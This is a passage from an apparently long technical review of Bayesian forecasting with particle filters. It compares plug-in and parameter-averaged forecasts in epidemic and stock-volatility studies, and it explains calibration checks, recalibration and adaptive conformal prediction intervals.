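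EpiFilter's posterior for η peaked at 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.102 to 0.143, so the default of 0.1 was just outside. When 100 cases are expected and R_t is near 1, the forecast standard deviation is roughly 16.2 cases with η = 0.10 and 17.7 with η = 0.12. This calculation treats the Poisson noise as normal and uses the steady-state formula for the random walk plus noise model. Estimating η instead of using the default widens the forecast interval by about 9%, and averaging over the remaining uncertainty about η widens it by another 0.2%.

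Faster reactions can still matter for policy. On 13 September 2021, the government announced that R_t was consistently below 1 and that it would relax restrictions the following week. That day, both averaged versions began to estimate R_t above 1. Default EpiFilter did so 7 days later, and default EpiEstim 17 days later. These delays are a good reason to stop using a default window, but they don't show that a forecaster who has already estimated k should average over it.

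### What averaging could not repair

Even after averaging, EpiEstim's intervals for R_t on the sine wave had only 81.1% coverage, because R_t never stays constant for several days in that simulation, whatever the value of k. Steyn and Parag found that EpiEstim's coverage gets worse as the number of cases rises, with or without averaging, because more cases narrow the intervals without reducing the bias. If R_t rises by 1% a day, a seven-day average is about 3% too low. The 95% interval extends 7.4% on either side of the estimate with 100 cases a day, which is wide enough to cover the true value, but only 2.3% with 1,000 cases a day, which is too narrow.

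The Poisson assumption is another weakness of both methods. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* (Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem. If reporting is more erratic than a Poisson distribution allows, the fitted k or η partly reflects the extra noise, so its posterior no longer describes only how fast R_t changes. Steyn and Parag report that their versions help with such noise, but they acknowledge as a limitation that neither model includes it.

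### A comparison with optimised parameters

The supplement to the same study comes closer to comparing plug-in and integrated methods. It uses two versions of EpiLPS, which fits a smooth curve to the course of an epidemic. Both versions learn the smoothing parameters from the data, but LPSMAP optimises them while LPSMALA averages over them (Gressani and colleagues, 2022, *EpiLPS*).

Steyn and Parag found that the averaging version performed better and was more robust. This comparison is more relevant than the main one because a default value can't explain the difference. However, *Other methods* gave the averaging version an advantage by pooling samples only for that version. The averaging version is plausibly better, but by how much is uncertain until someone scores both versions in the same way.

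### Volatility forecasts from one year of returns

Brown made the most direct comparison for financial data, using the four-parameter stochastic volatility model and S&P 500 fund described earlier. Brown estimated the posterior from the 251 returns of 2010 and forecast the 2,913 later returns with a plug-in filter at the posterior mean, the average of 100 filters run at posterior draws, and two versions of the Liu–West filter.

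Brown never updated the posterior after 2010, to put the first two methods at a disadvantage against the Liu–West filters. This design should also favour the averaged forecast over the plug-in forecast, because an error in the posterior mean stays in the plug-in forecast for more than eleven years, while the averaged forecast keeps some weight on other values. Even so, Brown concluded that all the methods produced similar forecasts.

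In a separate test on the 2010 data, the Liu–West filters' parameter draws matched those from PMMH poorly, but their forecasts of the later returns hardly differed from the other forecasts. If distorting the posterior barely changes a forecast, replacing the posterior with its mean probably won't change it much either.

There are several reasons why small differences could have escaped notice:

- Brown plotted the log scores and their running totals but did not report average scores or test the differences. An advantage of 0.0008 per date, as in the earlier example with a variance 5.5% too small, would add up to 2.3 over the whole period. The running total itself is in the thousands, so a gap of that size would be invisible on the plot.
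- The most detailed comparison shows, for each date, how the density at the outcome divides between three methods. It includes both Liu–West filters and the averaged forecast but leaves out the plug-in filter.
- Brown did not test the coverage of any intervals, although the tails are where averaging should matter most.
- The plug-in filter had 100 particles and the averaged forecast had 10,000. If particle noise gives the plug-in density a relative standard deviation of 10%, its log score is too low by about 0.005 per date, or 15 over the whole period. That could be larger than the effect of averaging.

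Brown also compared the methods' estimates of the current log-variance, which moved together. Two methods can agree on the expected log-variance and still disagree about the chance of a very large return, so these estimates are not full forecasts. The paper's printed formula for the expected squared return (equation 6) lacks an exponential. When daily returns have a variance of 1, their log-variance is zero, so the formula would give an expected squared return close to zero instead of close to 1. This error does not affect the results, because Brown used the log-variance estimates instead of the formula.

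### Four filters with the same averaging

Leung and colleagues varied the particle filter but averaged over θ in every case, so their study can't directly show how much averaging helps. Its log scores do provide some indirect evidence.

One study simulated 750 returns from a stochastic volatility model, used the first 500 as the initial sample, and forecast the other 250 one step ahead, refreshing the posterior draws every 50 dates. It repeated this with returns from a model that has jumps in both prices and volatility, although the fitted model has no jumps. It also made 254 forecasts of S&P 500 returns from April 2018 to April 2019. The forecasts are for the logarithm of the squared return, which changes the level of the log scores but not the differences between filters.

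| Data | Lowest average log score | Highest average log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, no jumps | −2.2072 | −2.2053 |
| Simulated, with jumps | −2.1862 | −2.1852 |
| S&P 500 | −2.2471 | −2.2381 |

PMMH was very inefficient with the worst of the four filters. On the data without jumps, its 5,000 draws were equivalent to only about 13 independent ones, compared with about 210 for the bootstrap filter. The worst filter still had the highest average log score on those data, by a margin that is surely noise, so an average over 13 effective draws was evidently good enough.

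The formula for the bias from a limited number of draws is consistent with this. With three parameters and 500 returns, the loss per forecast should be about 0.0002 with 13 draws and only 0.003 with a single random draw. A good point estimate should do better than a random draw, so the gain from averaging is probably below 0.003 here, too small to detect with 250 forecasts. The formula assumes well-estimated parameters, and the loss could be larger if the returns contain little information about some of them.

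The simulation without jumps supports only limited conclusions about calibration, because the prior practically ruled out the true persistence of log-variance. The true value was 0.2, but the prior was a Beta(20, 1.5) distribution, which has a mean of 0.93 and puts a probability of less than one in a billion on values below 0.3. So even with a correctly specified model, the simulation did not test calibration under ideal conditions.

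For the data with jumps, the four filters gave equally good forecasts from a wrong model. All four could have had the same badly calibrated tails, and the study does not report coverage, which would reveal this.

### Mpox forecasts and an autoregression

Temfack and Wyse used their ensemble version of SMC² to forecast daily mpox cases in the United States in 2022 with an epidemic model, averaging over its parameters. They forecast the next 14 days from each of nine dates, two weeks apart, and compared these forecasts with those from an autoregression, which predicts cases from recent case counts.

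| Forecast date | Epidemic model: coverage of 95% intervals | Autoregression: coverage | Epidemic model: mean absolute error | Autoregression: mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 August | 43% | 57% | 230.6 | 204.2 |
| 18 August | 100% | 100% | 78.5 | 52.1 |
| 1 September | 86% | 93% | 41.2 | 30.8 |
| 15 September | 100% | 79% | 25.4 | 41.2 |
| 13 October | 100% | 79% | 7.8 | 18.3 |
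| 24 November | 93% | 57% | 3.9 | 5.9 |

The autoregression had smaller errors around the peak, while the epidemic model did better from mid-September on. Over all nine dates, the epidemic model's intervals contained 115 of the 126 counts (91%), and the autoregression's contained 98 (78%). Each row covers only 14 days, whose errors tend to be correlated, so a figure of 43% or 100% for one date is weak evidence on its own.

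Temfack and Wyse attribute the forecasts' slow reaction at the peak partly to holding the transmission rate at its last estimated value. In the fitted model, the logarithm of the rate follows a random walk with a daily standard deviation of about 0.07, so after 14 days the rate could easily be 40% lower or 70% higher than at the start. Holding it constant left out this large source of uncertainty about the state, and the failure at the peak has little to do with θ. Temfack and Wyse also point out that they used the final case counts, which a forecaster in 2022 would not have had.

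The choice of model can change forecasts much more than averaging over θ usually does. Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling*, cite two studies in which a Hawkes model had forecast errors 20% to 38% smaller than those of a compartmental model. In a Hawkes model, each past case raises the expected number of new ones, while a compartmental model tracks the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people. A third study they cite found the opposite early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Their own method runs SMC² for both models and weights each by how well it predicted recent data, so it averages over models as well as parameters. They found that the combination can estimate the course of an epidemic better than either model alone.

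### Why the results differ

The choice of baseline explains most of the contrast between the large gains for EpiEstim and the nearly equal volatility forecasts. In the earlier examples, correcting a badly wrong value of q improved the log score by 0.115 per date, more than a hundred times the improvement from correcting a variance that was 5.5% too small. A study that replaces a bad default with a posterior mostly measures the gain from correcting the parameter value.

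The effect also depends on how much information there is about θ. In an extreme case, Brown's 2020 paper on the particle swarm filter forecasts 1,000 simulated returns by averaging over the prior, as if no data had informed the parameters. The true standard deviation of the daily shocks to log-variance was 1, and its prior was uniform from 0.5 to 2. With the filtered state and the other parameters held fixed, averaging over this prior makes the forecast variance 70% larger than at the true value. In the Auckland example, averaging over the posterior of η raised the forecast variance by about 0.4%.

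The posterior can be wide even when the series is long. Allowing for parameter uncertainty can also have little effect on forecasts from a short series. In Rodriguez's simulations with 50 observations and normal noise, described earlier, it changed the coverage of one-step 95% intervals by less than a percentage point, sometimes moving it away from 95%. Those simulations compared corrected intervals with intervals from estimated parameters, so they are closer to a direct test of that effect than the comparison with EpiEstim's default.

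The type of parameter matters because the filter can correct for some errors in θ but not others. One example is μ, the average log-variance, in a stochastic volatility model with a persistence of 0.97 and daily shocks of 0.2. If μ is wrong by 0.3, a log-variance forecast that ignored recent returns would also be wrong by 0.3, and the forecast standard deviation would be off by 16%. A Kalman filter for the log squared returns keeps adjusting the state to new returns, so it passes on only about a third of the error, and the standard deviation is off by 5%. This may be one reason Brown's forecasts changed so little, even with parameters from a single year.

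This does not help with parameters of the observation noise. If a model of reported cases has the wrong value of the reporting parameter κ, the forecast interval will have the wrong width even when the filtered number of infections is right. The smoothing parameters k and η determine how strongly the filter reacts to new data. A bad value makes the estimates lag whenever R_t changes, and the lag persists until someone changes the parameter. This is how the default window could fail so badly on the sine wave, where R_t changes continuously.

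## Finding the cause of miscalibration and correcting it

Suppose a forecaster's 95% intervals have contained only 90% of the last 500 outcomes. The shortfall is about five standard errors, so it is almost certainly real, but it could come from the parameters, the particles or the model. It helps to find the cause before choosing a remedy, because adding particles won't correct a wrong model, nor will a new model help if the parameter draws have collapsed onto one value.

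### Four tests

These tests run roughly from the quickest to the slowest.

1. Change the Monte Carlo settings. Repeat a few dozen forecasts with new random seeds, then with four times as many particles, then with four times as many parameter draws. Interval limits that scatter between seeds indicate Monte Carlo noise. Limits that shift consistently when N_x rises indicate bias from small filters.
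2. Compare plug-in and integrated forecasts on the same dates. If errors are roughly normal, intervals that cover 90% need to be 19% wider to cover 95%. If averaging over θ widens them by only 2%, fixing θ was not the main fault.
3. Refresh the parameter draws. Run PMMH afresh at a few forecast origins, including one just after a cluster of misses, and compare the new forecasts with the old. If θ moves along with the particles, also compare several independent runs of the filter. When their posterior means differ by a large fraction of the posterior standard deviation, the draws have degenerated.
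4. Simulate series from the fitted model and run the full procedure on them. If the intervals fail on simulated data too, the computation is at fault. If they fail only on the real data, suspect the model.

If the last test simulates data with θ fixed at its estimate, a correct program could miss its target slightly, because Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior (*Bayesian Workflow*, 2020). *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by treating the posterior as a new prior. It draws θ from the posterior, simulates new data, and computes a second posterior from the real and simulated data together.

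The same idea works for forecasts. One can draw a parameter value together with its own final state, simulate a continuation of the series from them, and forecast the continuation one step at a time, updating the posterior as usual. The PITs should then be uniform and independent, by Rosenblatt's result. Forty continuations of 100 dates each give 4,000 forecasts, about enough to tell 94% coverage from 95%.

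### Simulation-based calibration

A forecaster can also test the posterior draws directly, using the procedure that Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*.

1. Draw a parameter value θ̃ from the prior.
2. Simulate a series using θ̃.
3. Run the sampler on that series and keep L posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the L draws are smaller than θ̃. This count is the rank of θ̃.
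5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the sampler is correct, θ̃ and the L draws all come from the same posterior given the simulated series, so every rank from 0 to L is equally likely. Uneven histograms have the same meanings as for PITs, so a U shape, for example, means that the computed posteriors are too narrow. Successive PMMH draws are correlated, which produces false spikes at the ends of the histogram, so Talts and colleagues first thin the chain to roughly its effective sample size.

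The main drawback is computing time. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per bar of the histogram, so 20 bars take 400 runs of the sampler. At 10 seconds a run, that is a little over an hour for the simplest New Zealand epidemic model. With Brown's PMMH settings for stochastic volatility, it would take 18 days on one laptop, although the runs can be done in parallel.

Ranking only the parameters can't detect a program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior, because θ̃ and the draws would still have the same distribution and the histogram would be flat. The error described earlier, dividing the log-likelihood by the length of the series, comes close to this case. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, detect this fault by also ranking the likelihood of the simulated data at each parameter value.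 The likelihood would usually be far higher at θ̃ than at draws from the prior, so the fault would be obvious.

With a particle filter, this check needs new likelihood estimates for θ̃ and for every draw. PMMH's stored estimates are too high on average, so comparing them with a new estimate at θ̃ would make a correct sampler fail the check.

A flat histogram also shows calibration only on average over the prior. Säilynoja and colleagues show that errors in opposite directions can cancel, and that a small region of poor calibration can go unnoticed even when the real posterior lies inside it. Simulating from the posterior concentrates the test on the region that matters for the real data. But no version of simulation-based calibration can detect that the model is wrong for the real data, because the model generates the test data. A failed test also doesn't show whether the error is in the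 simulator, the model code or the sampler.

### Why averaging over θ does not repair a wrong model

Suppose daily case counts have a mean of 100 and, with the earlier reporting parameter κ = 0.018, a standard deviation of about 17. A forecaster fits a Poisson distribution with an unknown mean, which implies a standard deviation of 10. After n days, averaging over the posterior raises the forecast variance from 100 to 100(1 + 1/n). The true error variance is 280(1 + 1/n), so the 95% intervals cover about 76% of outcomes whether n is 10 or 1,000.

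The posterior in this example narrows around the correct mean, but a Poisson distribution with that mean is too narrow. Under standard regularity conditions, the posterior of a wrong model concentrates on the parameter value with the highest expected log score, but the intervals at that value can still be badly calibrated. Averaging over θ adds a variance of order 1/n, while the error from the wrong model does not shrink as n grows. If the model is biased, more data can make coverage worse, as Steyn and Parag found for EpiEstim when case numbers rose.

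In a model with a changing reproduction number, a higher σ can hide part of the problem by absorbing the extra reporting noise. The intervals may then have about the right width on average, but the forecasts react too strongly to each day's count. Correlated PITs would show this better than coverage.

### Intervals that are too wide

Averaging can also make intervals too wide when the data contain little information about θ. In the epidemic example worked by hand, suppose the outbreak has just begun and the posterior of σ is still close to its uniform prior from 0 to 1. The 95% interval for tomorrow then runs from roughly 30 to 350 cases. If the true σ is 0.24, an interval from about 60 to 164 would be enough. Unlike adding particles, using a prior based on earlier outbreaks would help here.

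Artificial noise on the parameters has a similar effect, and it persists as data accumulate. For example, if observations have variance 1 around a constant mean and a filter adds shocks with a standard deviation of 0.1 to that mean at every date, the filter's forecast variance settles at 1.105. The actual error variance is 1.05 rather than 1 because the filter keeps discounting old data, and the 95% intervals cover 95.6% of observations. With shocks of 0.5, they cover 97.6%. With the smaller shocks, about half of the extra width reflects forecasts that really are worse, so coverage alone understates the damage. Comparing the forecasts with those from a PMMH refit shows it more clearly.

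### What each remedy guarantees

If the four tests point to the model, the forecaster can change the model, change how it learns θ, or correct the finished intervals.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Richer model or time-varying parameters | Correct coverage at each date, averaged over the prior | The new model and prior are right, and the posterior is exact |
| Bayesian model averaging | Weight moves to the model with the best log score | One candidate is good enough |
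| Posterior fitted to a score | In the long run, the best value of θ for that score | Standard regularity conditions |
| Recalibration through past PITs | Correct coverage at the next date, averaged over possible histories | Past and future PITs are exchangeable |
| Adaptive conformal intervals | Correct average coverage in the long run | None on the data |

Only a richer model addresses the cause, and the PITs often suggest what to add. PITs that pile up near 0 and 1 suggest heavier-tailed or more variable observation noise, such as a negative binomial distribution instead of a Poisson. Misses that cluster in time suggest a variance that changes over time.

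In their combined epidemic model, Temfack and Wyse let the transmission rate and the reproduction number follow random walks but keep the other parameters constant, including the average incubation and infectious periods. They warn that letting every parameter drift can make likelihood estimates noisier, cause degeneracy and bias the comparison between models.

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. It protects against choosing the wrong candidate too early, but the weight usually ends up on one model. If one model's log score is better than another's by only 0.01 per date, its odds against the other grow by a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 dates. When all the candidates are wrong, a fixed mixture of two of them may forecast better than either alone, but the weights in ordinary model averaging will eventually move away from that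 mixture.

### Fitting θ to a forecast score

Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2019), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, accept that the model is wrong and look for the parameter values that forecast best by a chosen score S. They replace the log-likelihood with the sum of past one-step scores:

π_w(θ | y_{1:n}) ∝ p(θ) exp( w Σ_t S(P_θ^t, y_{t+1}) )

P_θ^t is the forecast made at date t with parameter θ, and w determines how much the data count relative to the prior. The log score with w = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. If w converges to a positive constant, then under regularity conditions the new posterior concentrates at rate 1/√n on the θ with the highest expected score. A larger w makes the posterior narrower, so its width depends partly on the forecaster's choice of w.

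In one test, they simulated skewed returns with stochastic volatility and fitted a much simpler model, in which today's variance depends only on yesterday's return. They compared the ordinary posterior with posteriors fitted to scores that reward accuracy in one tail, across 2,000 forecasts.

| Posterior fitted to | Log score | Lower-tail score | Upper-tail score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log score (ordinary posterior) | −1.3605 | −0.4089 | −0.2745 |
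| Lower 10% tail | −1.4420 | −0.3943 | −0.3833 |
| Upper 10% tail | −3.0067 | −1.4157 | −0.2397 |

Each posterior did best on its own score, but the one fitted to the upper tail did very badly everywhere else. The method is therefore useful when one part of the distribution matters most, such as large losses. For daily returns on the S&P 500 and a dollar index, fitting to tail accuracy brought the frequency of losses beyond the forecast limits closer to the stated level in every case. But the theorem guarantees only the best score available within the model, and coverage may still be poor.

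The models in these examples don't need a particle filter. If a model did need one, the forecaster would have to estimate each past score from particles, and the exponential of a noisy sum of scores is generally biased. The argument that PMMH is exact for any number of particles would then apply only with the log score and w = 1.

### Recalibration through past PITs

Recalibration leaves the model alone and adjusts its forecast distribution. Let G_t(u) be the share of past PITs that were at or below u. The corrected distribution function is

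F̃_t(y) = G_t(F_t(y))

If the true standard deviation is always 20% larger than forecast, about 2.5% of past PITs will be below 0.009. The corrected 95% interval then runs from the forecast's 0.9% quantile to its 99.1% quantile, which widens it by the required 20%.

A variant gives exact coverage in small samples. It is a form of conformal prediction, which sets the size of an interval by ranking past errors. With 99 past PITs, the interval includes every outcome whose PIT would be no further from ½ than the 95th smallest distance among the past PITs. If the PITs are continuous and exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next outcome falls inside the interval with probability 95/100.

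The 95% coverage of recalibrated intervals is an average over possible sets of past PITs. With sets of about 100, the true coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. In the earlier example with 40 observations, ignoring parameter uncertainty lowered coverage to about 94.3%. Recalibrating with 100 past forecasts would usually replace that small error with a larger random one, so it is worthwhile only for larger faults or much longer records. Recalibration is also of little use for 99.9% intervals without thousands of past PITs.

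Correct average coverage can hide large errors at particular dates. Suppose returns have variance 0.5 on 80% of days and 3 on the rest, with calm and turbulent days each coming in long spells, and the model assumes constant variance. Recalibrating its 95% intervals with plenty of data gives 95% coverage overall, but 99.6% on calm days and only 76% on turbulent ones.

### Adaptive conformal intervals

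Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the intervals continually. Let α be the target miss rate, and let e_t be 1 if the interval at date t missed and 0 otherwise. The forecaster issues an interval with a stated miss rate of α_t, then updates it:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t)

A miss makes the next interval wider, and a success makes it slightly narrower. For an integrated forecast, the interval can run between the α_t/2 and 1 − α_t/2 quantiles of the pooled draws. It must become the whole line if α_t falls below 0, and empty if α_t rises above 1. This keeps α_t between −γ and 1 + γ, so adding up the updates gives

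| (1/T) Σ_t e_t − α | ≤ ( max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ ) / (γT)

This bound holds for every possible series, however bad the model, but it is weak for typical samples. With α = α_1 = 0.05 and their step size of γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 191/T, so guaranteeing average coverage within one percentage point of the target takes 19,100 dates, or 76 years of daily returns. Actual coverage will usually be much closer to the target than the bound guarantees.

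A larger γ tightens the bound and makes the correction respond faster, but it also makes the intervals erratic. Even if the original forecasts were exactly right, the correction would make true coverage fluctuate from date to date, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points for γ = 0.005 and 3.4 for γ = 0.05. With γ = 0.05, two misses in a row starting from α_t = 0.05 make the next interval infinite.

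Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show how far this trade-off is unavoidable. They require the average miss rate after T dates to be within κT^(−β) of its target on every possible series, where κ is a constant and a larger β is a stricter requirement. If the data are in fact independent draws from one distribution and β is at most ½, the best such method's total error in coverage conditional on the past grows like √T, as it would without the requirement. If β is above ½, that error must grow like T^β. Even perfect intervals have chance runs of misses that move their average miss rate about 1/√T from the target, so a method that meets a stricter requirement has to make good intervals worse to offset those runs.

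The constant-step update corresponds to β = 1. Shrinking the steps over time reduces the fluctuations, but Gui and colleagues prove that their alternative accumulates less error for every β between 0 and 1. Their method uses ordinary conformal intervals and overrides them only when the next outcome could break the limit. The override outputs either the whole real line or an empty set, which keeps the method within the limit but is useless as a forecast.

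The long-run guarantee does not apply to any particular date. A forecaster could give the whole real line as the prediction interval on 95% of days and an empty set on the rest, and average coverage would be exactly 95%. As *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains, without assumptions about the data one can aim only for coverage on average over time.

### Conformal corrections for state-space forecasts

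The underlying model still matters after a conformal correction, because a model that tracks changing volatility better needs less correction. Gibbs and Candès forecast squared share returns with a standard volatility model, refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. Coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range expected by chance when they divided the errors by the predicted variance, but strayed much further from the 90% target when they did not.

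Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, make more use of the hidden state. Their state-space model switches between regimes, and they keep separate past errors and a separate α_t for each one. At each date, they combine the intervals of the most probable regimes, adding regimes until their probabilities total at least 1 − α. The particles of a switching model already provide these probabilities. In the example of calm and turbulent days, this method could widen the interval as soon as the model predicts turbulence, before any misses occur. The long-run guarantee holds even if the regime predictions are poor, but the faster reaction depends on good ones.

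Intervals for the hidden state itself are harder to correct, because nobody observes the state later. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) gives a method that guarantees coverage of the state even when the filter uses the wrong model, but the method needs separate calibration series with known states. An engineer might get these from a test track with accurate sensors. No such series exist for share volatility, and simulating them from the fitted model would again assume that the model is right.

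Forecasts of observations don't have this difficulty, since each outcome is soon observed. *conformalForecast* (2026), an R package, accepts forecasts from any source and adds several kinds of conformal interval. When new data arrive, it keeps the intervals already issued, which a valid coverage check requires. But it separates point forecasting from calibration, so a forecaster who gives it only the mean of a particle forecast may lose the particles' information about current volatility.
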